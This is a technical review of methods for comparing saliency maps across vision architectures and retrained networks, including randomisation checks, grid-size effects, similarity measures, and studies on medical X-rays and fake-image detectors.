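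For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the sign of the scores. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the bird was still visible in the map, and the absolute scores still had a rank correlation with the originals. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero almost at once. This happens because the method multiplies a gradient by the image. Suppose white ink (value 1) covers 20% of a black picture (value 0), and two networks have unrelated, normally distributed gradients. Both products are zero over the background. The expected Pearson correlation between the maps is 0 with the signs and about 0.58 without them. A retraining study that uses such a method should therefore keep the signs.

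Whether even Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test depends on how similarity is measured. Measured by SSIM, its maps before and after randomisation were about as similar as those of guided backpropagation, perhaps because SSIM gives high scores to areas that are blank in both maps.

A method that passes on Inception v3 may fail on another architecture, and some newer methods fail too. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that on VGG-19, the product of gradient and input still showed the bird whichever layer was randomised. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 for SplitLRP after the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16 were randomised. Some similarity can remain even when a method responds to the weights. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a method that searches for a mask preserving the network's output. After full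 randomisation, its masks still had a Pearson correlation of 0.28 with the originals, although the selected regions had an overlap of only 0.04.

It is therefore best to run the parameter test on every architecture in the comparison. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) ran it on ResNets, DenseNets and vision transformers by randomising ten layers chosen at random. But ten layers are a larger share of a shallow network than of a deep one, so randomising all layers is fairer.

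Maps that don't depend on a network's weights may still depend on its architecture, as Adebayo and colleagues point out. All runs of VGG-16 would then produce one kind of map and all runs of ResNet-152 another. Agreement would be high within architectures and low between them, just as it would be if the architectures had learned different strategies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating any analysis of a trained network on the same architecture with random weights. In a retraining study, this means also calculating $T$, the gap between within- and between-architecture agreement, for untrained networks. If $T$ is already large before training, the gap after training is not evidence of different learned strategies.

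*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. Whether a method passes also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to classify the digit and another the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed, as its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. If a picture contains only one object, a correct map and a meaningless one may both highlight it, so test images should contain several objects.

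### Grid size

For a 224 × 224 pixel input, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet has a 7 × 7 grid, while VGG-16's has a 14 × 14 grid. ResNet halves the resolution one more time, so each of its cells has four times the area of a VGG-16 cell. This makes ResNet's Grad-CAM maps smoother, regardless of what the two networks have learned.

Suppose both networks rely on the same patch of 16 × 16 pixels, and each map is positive only in the cell that contains the patch. VGG-16's positive region has 256 pixels and ResNet's has 1,024, so their intersection over union is 0.25 even though both networks use the same evidence. Top-k overlap compares regions of equal size, but the difference in cell size still affects it. The top 5% of the image covers about ten VGG-16 cells or two and a half ResNet cells, so VGG-16's most salient pixels can lie in ten separate places and ResNet's in only two or three.

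Enlarging both maps to the same size does not restore the detail that ResNet's grid lacks. It is better to reduce VGG-16's grid to 7 × 7 by averaging blocks of four cells before Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero. For example, four cells with totals of 3, −1, −1 and −1 average 0, but setting the negative totals to zero first raises the average to 0.75.

Taking ResNet's map from an earlier layer with a 14 × 14 grid would also match the sizes, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM works poorly on earlier layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, maps from the last set of blocks located the cat and the dog in a picture, while maps from earlier sets with finer grids did not. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers behaved similarly.

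A researcher can also measure how much the grid matters by comparing each VGG-16 map with its own 7 × 7 version, after enlarging both. If the two versions have an average correlation of 0.8, for example, then a correlation of 0.7 between VGG-16 and ResNet maps is close to what identical strategies would produce.

### Comparing methods at matched layers

Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while integrated gradients explains the whole network down to the pixels. Rao, Böhle and Schiele tested how much this matters on VGG11 and ResNet18 in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. They joined four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid, computed a map for one of the classes, and measured the share of positive saliency that fell in the correct quarter. A uniform map would score 0.25. At the pixels, gradient-based methods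 put positive scores almost as often outside the correct quarter as inside it. At the last convolutional layer, integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM. The apparent difference between the methods was largely due to the layer at which each was applied, so a comparison of architectures should use the same stage of every network, such as the last grid before the head.

Even when maps are taken from the same stage of each network, the architecture can affect how the method performs. Rao and colleagues blurred the noisy maps produced by multiplying the gradient by the input. More blurring made VGG11's maps much more accurate, but not ResNet18's. They suspected batch normalization, which ResNet18 has and their VGG11 lacked. Batch normalization centres the values passed to the next layer around zero, so the sign of a feature's contribution becomes largely arbitrary. When they tested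 a VGG11 with batch normalization, blurring no longer helped consistently.

Unlike ResNet and EfficientNet, the standard VGG-16 has no batch normalization. Using a version of VGG-16 that includes it removes this difference. However, the work on compositional networks suggests that batch normalization can also affect the strategy itself, so conclusions about the version with batch normalization may not apply to the original.

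Grad-CAM can also hide a difference in strategy. In another experiment, Rao and colleagues processed the four photographs separately, so that only one of them could affect a given class score. Two opposite corners contained photographs of the same class. Grad-CAM highlighted both corners, though one had no influence on the score. This happened because the method averages each feature map's gradient over all positions. So a network that relies on one of two similar eyes could have the same Grad-CAM map as a network that relies on both. Occlusion did not have this problem, because covering the disconnected photograph left the score unchanged.

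### Maps that are similar for every class

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested whether maps depend on the class they are supposed to explain. For each correctly classified image, they computed maps for the two most probable classes and measured the share of the top 5% of pixels that the maps had in common. A method passed on a network if the median share was significantly below 50%. This criterion is lenient, because two maps that share half of their top pixels have a top-5% overlap of one third, about thirteen times the chance level for scattered pixels.

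The researchers tested five existing methods and their own, CASE. Before computing the map for a class, CASE removes the part of that class's gradient shared with the classes the network most often confuses it with. The table shows which methods passed on networks pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, last normalization |
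|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Grad-CAM++ | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ablation-CAM | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| LayerCAM | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Score-CAM | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| CASE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With the last convolution, DenseNet-201 is the only architecture on which all six methods passed. To check whether this result depended on a single training run, Williamson and colleagues retrained DenseNet-201 on CIFAR-100 with five seeds. Every method passed each time, and the methods ranked in the same order. They concluded that class-specific maps are a stable property of the architecture.

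The last column of the table makes this doubtful. When Williamson and colleagues took the maps from the normalization layer just before the classifier, four of the six methods failed. In DenseNet-201, the last convolution outputs only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier, because the dense connections carry the others past it. They attribute the class-specific maps to sparse activity, with fewer than 20 active channels per class, but their other architectures had several hundred active channels, which a layer with 32 channels cannot have. An effect of this layer would recur with every seed, so the five retrainings cannot rule it out. They retrained only DenseNet-201, so the experiment does not show how much the maps of VGG-19 or ResNet-50 vary between seeds.

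Maps that look similar for every class may show little more than where the object is, which can inflate agreement between architectures. A researcher can check for this by measuring how much the maps for the two most probable classes overlap in each architecture, and by repeating the main comparison with a contrastive method such as CASE.

Deleting the salient pixels may not show which map is better. On ResNet-50, blanking out the top 5% of pixels lowered the network's confidence by 0.13 to 0.14 with all six methods, although only two of them had passed the class test.

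### Methods that work better on some networks

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, applied nine saliency methods to twelve networks of five architectures, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 but not VGG or EfficientNet. One of their measures counts a map as correct if a box around its salient area matches the box that people drew around the object. On this measure, Grad-CAM averaged 62%, with a spread of 14 points across networks. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the most influential region of a given size, averaged 59%, with a spread of only 2.5 points. If Grad-CAM highlights the object in one architecture and misses it in another, the second network may rely on the background, or Grad-CAM may work less well on that network.

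The Deletion score is a popular way to decide between these explanations. It blanks out the most salient pixels step by step and records the probability the network assigns to the class, which should fall quickly if the map is right. But Nourelahi and colleagues found that a network's average Deletion score correlated at 0.88 with its average confidence. A less confident network starts from a lower probability, so its maps get a better score whatever they highlight. Comparing each map with a random map on the same network corrects for this.

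Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, tested fifteen saliency methods on two detectors of AI-generated photographs in marketplace reviews. They blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and compared the fall in the detector's output with the fall from blurring random regions. Both detectors used the same frozen vision transformer as a backbone, but their training images had different compression histories. One detector classified 96 of 100 locally edited photographs as real, and none of the methods did measurably better than a random map on it. On the other detector, twelve did for edited photographs and eight for fully generated ones.

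The three methods that failed on the edited photographs were all variants of Grad-CAM, and they also failed on the generated ones. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, so this result may not carry over to convolutional networks such as VGG or ResNet. But it shows that a method that works well for object recognition may not work for detectors, where the evidence may be spread over the whole image.

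The maps were also a poor guide to which method had passed. A simple edge map had its highest point inside the edited area in 65% of the photographs, more often than any saliency method that produced a usable map for every photograph. The figure for occlusion was 60.5%. But blurring the regions highlighted by the edge map had no measurable advantage over blurring random ones, while blurring those highlighted by occlusion had one of the largest advantages.

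If a network's output barely changes whatever part of the image is blurred, as with the unresponsive detector, its map may be mostly noise, and low agreement with another network's map is not evidence about strategy. A retraining study should therefore check that each architecture passes the comparison with random maps before comparing it with the others. The test should also use more than one replacement for the deleted pixels, because on the unresponsive detector, replacing them with the average colour instead of a blur reversed the sign of the result for one family of methods.

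### Two methods of different kinds

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied several explanation methods to a single pretrained ResNet-18, so the differences between the maps could not come from the network. The rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, was 0.001. A researcher who used one method for VGG-16 and the other for ResNet-152 would probably find almost no agreement, even if the two networks used the same strategy.

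The maps from LIME and KernelSHAP, an approximation of SHAP, had a rank correlation of 0.90 on the same network. This is weak evidence that either is right, because KernelSHAP fits the same kind of linear formula as LIME and the two may share the same errors. Both also scored whole patches, which makes agreement easier than scoring single pixels, as the gradient methods did.

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such disagreements in their work. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, participants either used an arbitrary rule to resolve the disagreements, such as relying on a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

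Two kinds of network can also appear to differ under one mapping method but not under another. Nourelahi and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks of the same architectures trained on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors. With gradient-based methods, the maps of the adversarially trained networks located the object significantly better. Grad-CAM and methods that hide parts of the image showed no significant difference.

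A claimed difference between architectures should therefore hold under at least two different kinds of method. Grad-CAM and occlusion are a suitable pair because occlusion uses no gradients, but LIME and KernelSHAP are too similar to count as two. The researcher should calculate agreement within and between architectures separately for each method, without comparing one method's maps with the other's. A difference that appears with only one method shows that the method's maps differ, but doesn't yet show that the networks use different strategies.

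## Retraining the same architecture

Results on how much retraining changes a network's saliency maps seem to contradict each other. For ResNet-18 networks trained on handwritten digits, Watson and colleagues reported an explanation consistency of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Re Depaolini and Hasson found a mean correlation of about 0.85 between the LIME maps of ten networks with the same architecture. Much of this gap is probably due to differences in how the studies measured similarity and how much of the network they retrained.

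### Telling two networks apart by their maps

Watson and colleagues asked whether details of training that have nothing to do with the task affect a network's explanations. They trained several kinds of network on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, along with a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier that is not a neural network. They also fine-tuned a pretrained DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection, using the 77,483 images labeled as showing or not showing edema, an excess of fluid. Of these images, 47% showed edema.

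They trained each model repeatedly, changing the seed, the order of the training images or the dropout rate. They computed SHAP maps of the test images for every trained model, and integrated gradients for some of them.

To compare two trained networks, they pooled the maps of both and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to guess which network each map came from. Let $M$ be the accuracy of these guesses, averaged over ten rounds of cross-validation. If the two sets of maps are indistinguishable, the classifier can only guess at random and $M=0.5$. If it is always right, $M=1$. The distance $|M-0.5|$ therefore lies between 0 and 0.5. Doubling it gives a measure of separability from 0 to 1, and subtracting that from 1 gives the consistency:

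$$C=1-2\,|M-0.5|$$

With more than two runs, the separability is averaged over the pairs of runs and then subtracted from 1. For example, four convolutional networks trained on MNIST with different seeds had $M$ between 0.973 and 0.979, so $C$ was between 0.04 and 0.05.

The table shows their main results. The last column converts each consistency back into the classifier's average accuracy, which is $1-C/2$.

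| Model | Images | Method | Accuracy on the task | $C$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | MNIST | SHAP | 94.1% | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | MNIST | SHAP | 99.1% | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Fully connected network | MNIST | SHAP | 98.1% | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Convolutional network, two layers | MNIST | SHAP | 99.0% | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Convolutional network, one layer | MNIST | SHAP | 98.3% | 0.03 | 0.99 |
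| ResNet-18 | MNIST | SHAP | 99.4% | 0 | 1 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | SHAP | 75.7% | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional network, two layers | MNIST | Integrated gradients | 99.0% | 0 | 1 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | Integrated gradients | 75.7% | 0.17 | 0.92 |

Watson and colleagues conclude that deep networks learn different features each time they are trained, some of them probably spurious, and that SVMs do not have this problem. They consider it a serious obstacle to using such networks in medicine. The 0.33 for DenseNet-121 means that a linear classifier could tell which run a map came from 83% of the time, not that a third of the explanation survives retraining.

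### What a consistency of zero shows

The classifier can separate two sets of maps perfectly even if the maps are nearly identical. Suppose each map has 784 pixels, as in MNIST, and each pixel's score varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. A second network produces the same maps, but with scores 0.2 higher in one fixed half of the pixels and 0.2 lower in the other half. The two maps of any image then have a Pearson correlation of about 0.98.

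A linear classifier can add up the scores in the first half and subtract those in the second. The result averages 0 for the first network and 0.2 × 784 = 157 for the second, with a standard deviation of √784 = 28. A cut-off halfway between these averages identifies the network correctly 99.7% of the time, so $C$ is 0.005. In real maps, neighbouring pixels have similar scores, which makes small offsets harder to detect, but the classifier can still combine many small differences as long as they recur in every image.

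Watson and colleagues' own results show a sign of such an offset. For the four convolutional networks, they also report the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It was between 0.89 and 0.99 for networks with different seeds. For two distributions that are both symmetrical around zero, the statistic cannot exceed 0.5, however different their spread. A value of 0.97 means that at least 97% of one network's scores, but at most 3% of the other's, are at or below some cut-off. If the test compared the pooled pixel scores, as the description suggests, almost all of one network's scores were higher than almost all of the other's. An offset that covers the whole picture, including the blank margins, does not indicate that the networks rely on different strokes of the digit.

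Watson and colleagues chose the classifier because they thought common measures, such as cosine similarity, could not quantify small but important changes. The classifier detects such changes, but $C$ does not measure their size.

A high $C$ can also mislead, because the classifier receives one map at a time and doesn't compare the two networks' maps of the same image. Suppose one network relies on the left eye in half the pictures and the right eye in the rest, and another network relies on the other eye in each picture. Both sets contain the same mixture of maps, so the classifier performs at chance and $C$ is 1, even though the two maps of each picture don't overlap.

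The SVM's 0.94 is not very surprising, because training an SVM is a convex optimisation problem with essentially one best solution, so the seed and the order of the images shouldn't matter much. The SVM is therefore a useful control, since it shows that $C$ comes out close to 1 when retraining barely changes the model. The result doesn't show that SVMs rely on better evidence, and this SVM had the lowest accuracy of all the models trained on MNIST.

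As further evidence, Watson and colleagues plotted the differences between the SHAP maps of two DenseNet-121 runs over three X-rays. Some differences lay over the lungs and heart, and they interpret these as a change in the medically relevant features the network uses. Others lay in the background, and they interpret these as a change in its spurious cues. However, a small relative change in a large SHAP score produces a large difference. If two networks both relied on the lungs, one slightly more than the other, their maps would also differ most over the lungs.

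They also checked whether the maps vary because SHAP and integrated gradients are unreliable, using three measures of explanation quality. Infidelity is the error in using a map to predict how the output changes when the input changes. Sensitivity is how much the map changes when the input changes slightly. Explanation accuracy is how well a new model can learn the original task from the maps alone. Consistency correlated only weakly with infidelity (0.4) and sensitivity (−0.3). They concluded that quality measures cannot detect inconsistency, and that if the maps are faithful, the inconsistency must come from the trained networks.

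This reply is partly convincing, especially since two quite different saliency methods gave low consistency. But a weak correlation between quality and consistency does not show that the maps are faithful. The estimate is also imprecise: if each of the nine models explained with SHAP counts as one point, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to 0.8. Even perfectly faithful maps would not establish how large the difference is, because two networks that differ by a small offset can both have faithful maps. The reply supports the claim that the difference comes from the networks, but not the claim that they use different regions.

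Other evidence shows that the seed can make a large difference. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) trained vision transformers under six controlled configurations, with three seeds each, and sorted the resulting maps into three patterns, which it calls aligned, inverted and unexplainable. The training data made some patterns more likely but did not determine the outcome. In one configuration, the three seeds produced all three patterns. Two runs can therefore differ by more than a small offset, and $C$ does not distinguish a small offset from these larger differences.

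### Repeat runs on chest X-rays

Arun and colleagues compared the two maps of each image directly. They used 10,675 X-rays labelled for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and 14,863 labelled for pneumonia. They fine-tuned InceptionV3 twice and DenseNet-121 once on each collection, starting from ImageNet weights.

The three networks performed about equally well on each task. Their AUCs were 0.889, 0.907 and 0.909 for collapsed lungs and 0.936, 0.940 and 0.927 for pneumonia. AUC is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen diseased patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Both architectures ended in a grid of 10 × 10 cells, so grid size was not a problem either.

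The researchers applied eight saliency methods and measured the similarity of the resulting maps with SSIM. One method, XRAI, starts from integrated gradients but scores whole regions of the image instead of single pixels. The text gives the exact SSIM for the most and least similar methods, and the table shows whether the others fell above or below 0.5. The columns headed "different images" give the average SSIM between one InceptionV3's maps of two different images, over 50 random pairs. The researchers calculated this average for their randomisation test.

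| Method | Collapsed lung: different images | Two InceptionV3 runs | InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 | Pneumonia: different images | Two InceptionV3 runs | InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.24 | < 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.20 | < 0.5 | < 0.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.18 | < 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | < 0.5 | < 0.5 | 0.21 | < 0.5 | < 0.5 |
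| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.50 | < 0.5 | < 0.5 | 0.60 | < 0.5 | < 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.44 | < 0.5 | < 0.5 | 0.54 | > 0.5 | > 0.5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.36 | < 0.5 | < 0.5 | 0.30 | > 0.5 | < 0.5 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.63 | > 0.5 | < 0.5 | 0.56 | > 0.5 | > 0.5 |
| XRAI | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

XRAI had the highest agreement in every comparison, but for collapsed lungs, its agreement between retrained networks (0.64) was almost the same as between maps of unrelated images (0.63). SmoothGrad's maps of the same image from two runs were less similar than one network's maps of different images. This can happen because one network's maps share a general brightness and noise level, which affects SSIM. Comparing maps of different images across two runs would probably give a lower baseline.

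The randomisation test makes XRAI's result even less informative. After Arun and colleagues replaced all the weights of InceptionV3 with random numbers, its XRAI maps for collapsed lungs still had an SSIM of 0.81 with the originals, so the trained network's maps were more similar to those of a random network than to those of a retrained one. For pneumonia, the retrained network's maps were more similar to the originals (0.84) than the random network's were (0.72), so part of the agreement between the trained networks' maps does seem to depend on what the networks learned.

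Grad-CAM is more useful here because its maps changed a great deal when the weights were random. On the pneumonia images, their SSIM with the original maps fell to 0.37. Maps from separate training runs, and from different architectures, had an SSIM above 0.5. This suggests that the networks use some of the same evidence, but if the SSIM was only just above 0.5, it would not exceed the 0.54 for different images.

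Agreement was lower between architectures than within InceptionV3 for all eight methods on the pneumonia images, and for five of them on collapsed lungs. XRAI's agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.75 on pneumonia and from 0.64 to 0.49 on collapsed lungs. All the pneumonia differences were statistically significant (p < 0.005), but each collection had only three networks, so another pair of runs might have given a different gap.

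Arun and colleagues also trained two networks of each of two types that mark where a disease is. Two U-Nets, which outline collapsed lungs pixel by pixel, reached an SSIM of 0.98, and two RetinaNets, which draw boxes around pneumonia, reached 0.80. The researchers recommend such networks for finding abnormalities. The comparison is less relevant to detection strategies, because these networks are trained to reproduce areas that doctors have marked, which pushes them towards the same output. Most of a U-Net's output is also blank, which raises SSIM further.

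A shorter paper by the same group ranked the saliency methods differently. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compared five of the methods on the pneumonia images by Spearman correlation. Grad-CAM, not XRAI, gave the most similar maps for InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121. The change of measure is a likely reason, but the networks may also have been different, since the paper reports an AUC of 0.98 for its InceptionV3.

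### Bone X-rays

In *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of evaluation on MURA, a collection of X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders. They tested six of the eight methods, leaving out guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, and measured similarity by intersection over union instead of SSIM. Three radiologists drew boxes around the fractures, implants and other abnormalities, and the average overlap between radiologists was 0.61.

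Saliency maps from networks of the same architecture had overlaps ranging from 0.43 for SmoothGrad to 0.55 for integrated gradients. Across different architectures, the overlaps ranged from 0.25 for SmoothGrad to 0.50 for XRAI. SmoothGrad was again the least stable method. XRAI's maps changed with the weights in this study, unlike in Arun and colleagues' study.

How much agreement these figures represent depends on how much of the picture each map selected, since two random selections of 40% of the pixels would overlap by 0.25. The radiologists' 0.61 is also an imperfect standard because it measures agreement on where the abnormality is, and two networks could agree perfectly on some other part of the picture that also predicts the label.

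### Which part of training matters

Neither X-ray study separates the effects of the starting weights, the order of the images and dropout. Apicella and colleagues separated these effects, using far more training runs. They trained ResNet-20 on two image collections, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a small fully connected network on three tabular datasets: acoustic measurements of spoken letters, handwritten digits each reduced to 64 numbers, and artificial waveforms.

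One study trained four pools of 100 networks on each of five datasets. The networks differed only in their starting weights in the first pool, only in the order of the training examples in the second, only in which units dropout switched off in the third, and in all three in the fourth. Repeating this for four batch sizes gave 80 pools and 8,000 networks. Within each pool, the study kept the networks whose accuracy was within a tolerance of the best, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, and compared their maps from four saliency methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer.

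Their similarity score is the proportion of the top $k$ per cent of features that two maps have in common. It is higher than top-k overlap unless the maps share all of these features or none.

On the tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced the least similar maps. The maps were more similar when only the order of the examples or the dropout units changed, and changing everything at once gave about the same result as changing the starting weights alone. This pattern held for all four methods. The starting weights also had the largest effect on accuracy. For spoken letters, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points when the starting weights varied, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 when only the example order or the dropout units did.

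On the image datasets, the differences between the sources were much smaller. The standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.5 points, but the networks often disagreed about individual images. On CIFAR-10, where average accuracy was about 86%, up to about half the test images received different labels from at least two networks in the selected set. On Fashion-MNIST, the share was typically below 20%. The similarity of the maps barely changed with the strictness of the accuracy tolerance.

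Apicella and colleagues suggest several reasons for the contrast between images and tables. One is that convolutional networks may learn similar basic features in every run. Another is that chance agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top 10% contains about 307 values instead of a handful. The second explanation is doubtful, because two random selections of 10% share 10% of their members on average, whatever the total. A tendency to score the centre of every picture highly would be a better explanation. They acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish the effect of the data from that of the architecture, because they never trained both kinds of network on the same dataset.

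Black and colleagues also found low agreement on tabular data. On a credit-risk dataset, networks with similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features.

The finding that the starting weights matter most seems to conflict with Watson and colleagues' results. For their fully connected network, $C$ was 0.062 when the order of the images changed, 0.066 when the seed changed and 0.069 when the dropout rate changed. They concluded that networks are about equally sensitive to all three. But $C$ barely changes near its lower limit, even when the maps change a lot. If the offset in the earlier example grows from 0.2 to 1, the correlation between the two maps falls from 0.98 to 0.71, while $C$ falls only from 0.005 to practically zero. The three changes could therefore have had very different effects on the maps and still given almost the same $C$.

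### Measure and depth of retraining

The results on starting weights help explain why studies that retrain less of the network tend to find more stable maps. Re Depaolini and Hasson, for example, obtained their correlation of 0.85 with frozen backbones. Watson and colleagues' fine-tuned DenseNet-121 also fits this pattern, since it was more consistent than their small networks on MNIST, but this is weak support because the images, the architecture and the number of pixels available to the classifier also differed.

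Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how much a network's maps changed after part of its backbone was unfrozen. They trained DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3 to sort chest X-rays into five classes, first with the backbone frozen for ten epochs (passes through the training images), then with some of its layers unfrozen for ten more. They compared each network's maps from epochs 8 and 19, using the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs. For each network, both epochs come from the same training run, so the results do not measure agreement between runs.

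| Method | Architecture | Overlap between the stages | Pearson correlation between the stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| LayerCAM | DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| LayerCAM | ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Grad-CAM++ | DenseNet201 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM++ | InceptionV3 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Grad-CAM++ | ResNet50V2 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

Elangovan and Ting emphasise that, measured by overlap, the most stable architecture is InceptionV3 with LayerCAM but DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. They argue that no one should call a network's explanations stable without naming the saliency method. The choice of similarity measure matters at least as much. In their figures, ResNet50V2 is the most stable architecture by correlation under both saliency methods, although it has the lowest overlap under both.

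The overlap calculation may explain this. It rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 and counts every pixel above 0.2 as salient, so most of the image could count as salient in a map with broad, smooth peaks. Two random selections that each cover seven eighths of the pixels have an overlap of 0.78, the same as the highest value in the table. InceptionV3's maps may therefore overlap heavily because they are broad, even if the pattern of scores inside them has changed. Selecting the same share of pixels from every map, as top-k overlap does, would rule this out.

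Large differences between individual maps are compatible with the stable region-level correlations in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* and the stable ranking of methods in Williamson and colleagues' retrainings. A network can keep relying on the same broad region after retraining while the scores of individual pixels inside it change considerably.

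## Comparing VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet on real and generated images

Studies comparing the saliency maps of fake-image detectors usually train each architecture only once. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained ten heads on each of six architectures, including members of the VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet families. Their results are therefore more informative about architecture, although their networks predicted human ratings rather than detecting fakes.

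### Detectors trained once

Castaneda and colleagues reviewed Grad-CAM maps from their ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-base and ViT-b32 models, and chose six test images to illustrate the patterns they saw most often. ResNet-50's maps tended to highlight the nose and mouth, while ConvNeXt-base's tended to highlight the eyes and the bridge of the nose. The maps of ViT-b32, a transformer, more often highlighted several separate parts of the image. The researchers suggest that ConvNeXt-base's greater capacity may make it better at detecting certain face manipulations.

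The researchers mention the nose and mouth when discussing ResNet-50's errors, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Each map shows evidence for whichever class the network predicted, so if ResNet-50 labelled a forged face as real and ConvNeXt-base labelled it as fake, their maps show evidence for opposite answers. The researchers also tuned each architecture separately, and the best learning rate for ResNet-50 was ten times that for the other two.

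Even with matched labels and settings, comparing one checkpoint per architecture could not separate the effect of architecture from chance. Suppose architecture had no effect, and each training run was equally likely to produce a network that relied on the upper or the lower half of the face. One ResNet-50 and one ConvNeXt-base would then rely on different halves in half of studies. With three networks, at least one would differ from the others in three quarters of studies. The difference would look systematic because each checkpoint would rely on the same half of the face in every image.

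The contrast between convolutional networks and transformers has somewhat better support. *Benchmarking Spatial, Spectral, and Self-Supervised Cues for Face Forgery Detection* reported a similar contrast for other networks and other faces, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The saliency method could still explain the contrast, because no variant of Grad-CAM did measurably better than a random map on the transformer-based detectors that Kuturin and colleagues tested.

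*Deepfake Geography* (2025), a study of generated satellite images, chose a different saliency method to suit each family of networks. It used Grad-CAM for ResNet-50 and found that the maps showed little sensitivity to the image as a whole. Because the method changed with the network, we can't tell whether this result is due to ResNet-50 or to Grad-CAM.

### Differences in training data

The training images can matter as much as the architecture. *Cross-Dataset Deepfake Detection* (Brodarič, Štruc and Peer, 2024) compared three detectors on FaceForensics++, a collection of 1,000 face videos with forged versions made by several techniques. The first was Xception, a convolutional network. The second, HF-FFD, added a stage that extracts fine image noise before an Xception classifier. The third, SBI, was an EfficientNet-B4 trained only on real faces and on real faces blended with altered copies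 of themselves. EfficientNet-B4 and Xception therefore differed in both architecture and training data, and either could explain a difference between their maps.

The researchers also trained Xception and HF-FFD separately on each of seven types of forgery, which keeps each network's architecture fixed while the training data changes. Xception's maps covered the eyes, nose and mouth after training on Deepfakes, Face2Face and NeuralTextures. After training on DiffFace, whose forgeries come from a diffusion model, they typically highlighted a circular area. HF-FFD's maps centred on the root of the nose for Deepfakes, on the mouth for DiffFace, and on the groove between nose and mouth for Face2Face and NeuralTextures. On genuine faces, HF-FFD's maps highlighted the eyes regardless of the forgery type used in training.

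There was only one network per type of forgery, so chance could also have produced some of these differences. But the networks' performance suggests that the differences came from the training data. The three Xception networks with similar maps could detect each other's forgeries, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.99. On the same three types, the network trained on DiffFace scored between 0.51 and 0.61, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Anyone comparing the maps of two published detectors should therefore first check that both were trained on the same images.

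Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, trained a vision transformer and three versions of ResNet-50 on the same 162,000 photographs and 209,000 generated images. The ResNet-50 versions differed in how many layers the researchers retrained. Average F1 scores, which penalise both missed fakes and false alarms, ranged from 93.8 to 95.9 out of 100. The ResNet-50 versions differed more on particular generators. On images from the generator GLIDE, retraining the final layer and the last block gave a score of 86.2, but retraining one more block lowered it to 74.8. Retraining more or less of a network can therefore affect which fakes it detects, even with the same layout and training images.

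Poletti and colleagues compared the networks' saliency maps with human judgements. They asked 100 people to mark one or two points that looked artificial in generated images, and combined the points for each image into a human map. They then checked which of sixteen saliency methods produced maps closest to the human map. The best method varied with the detector and the kind of image.

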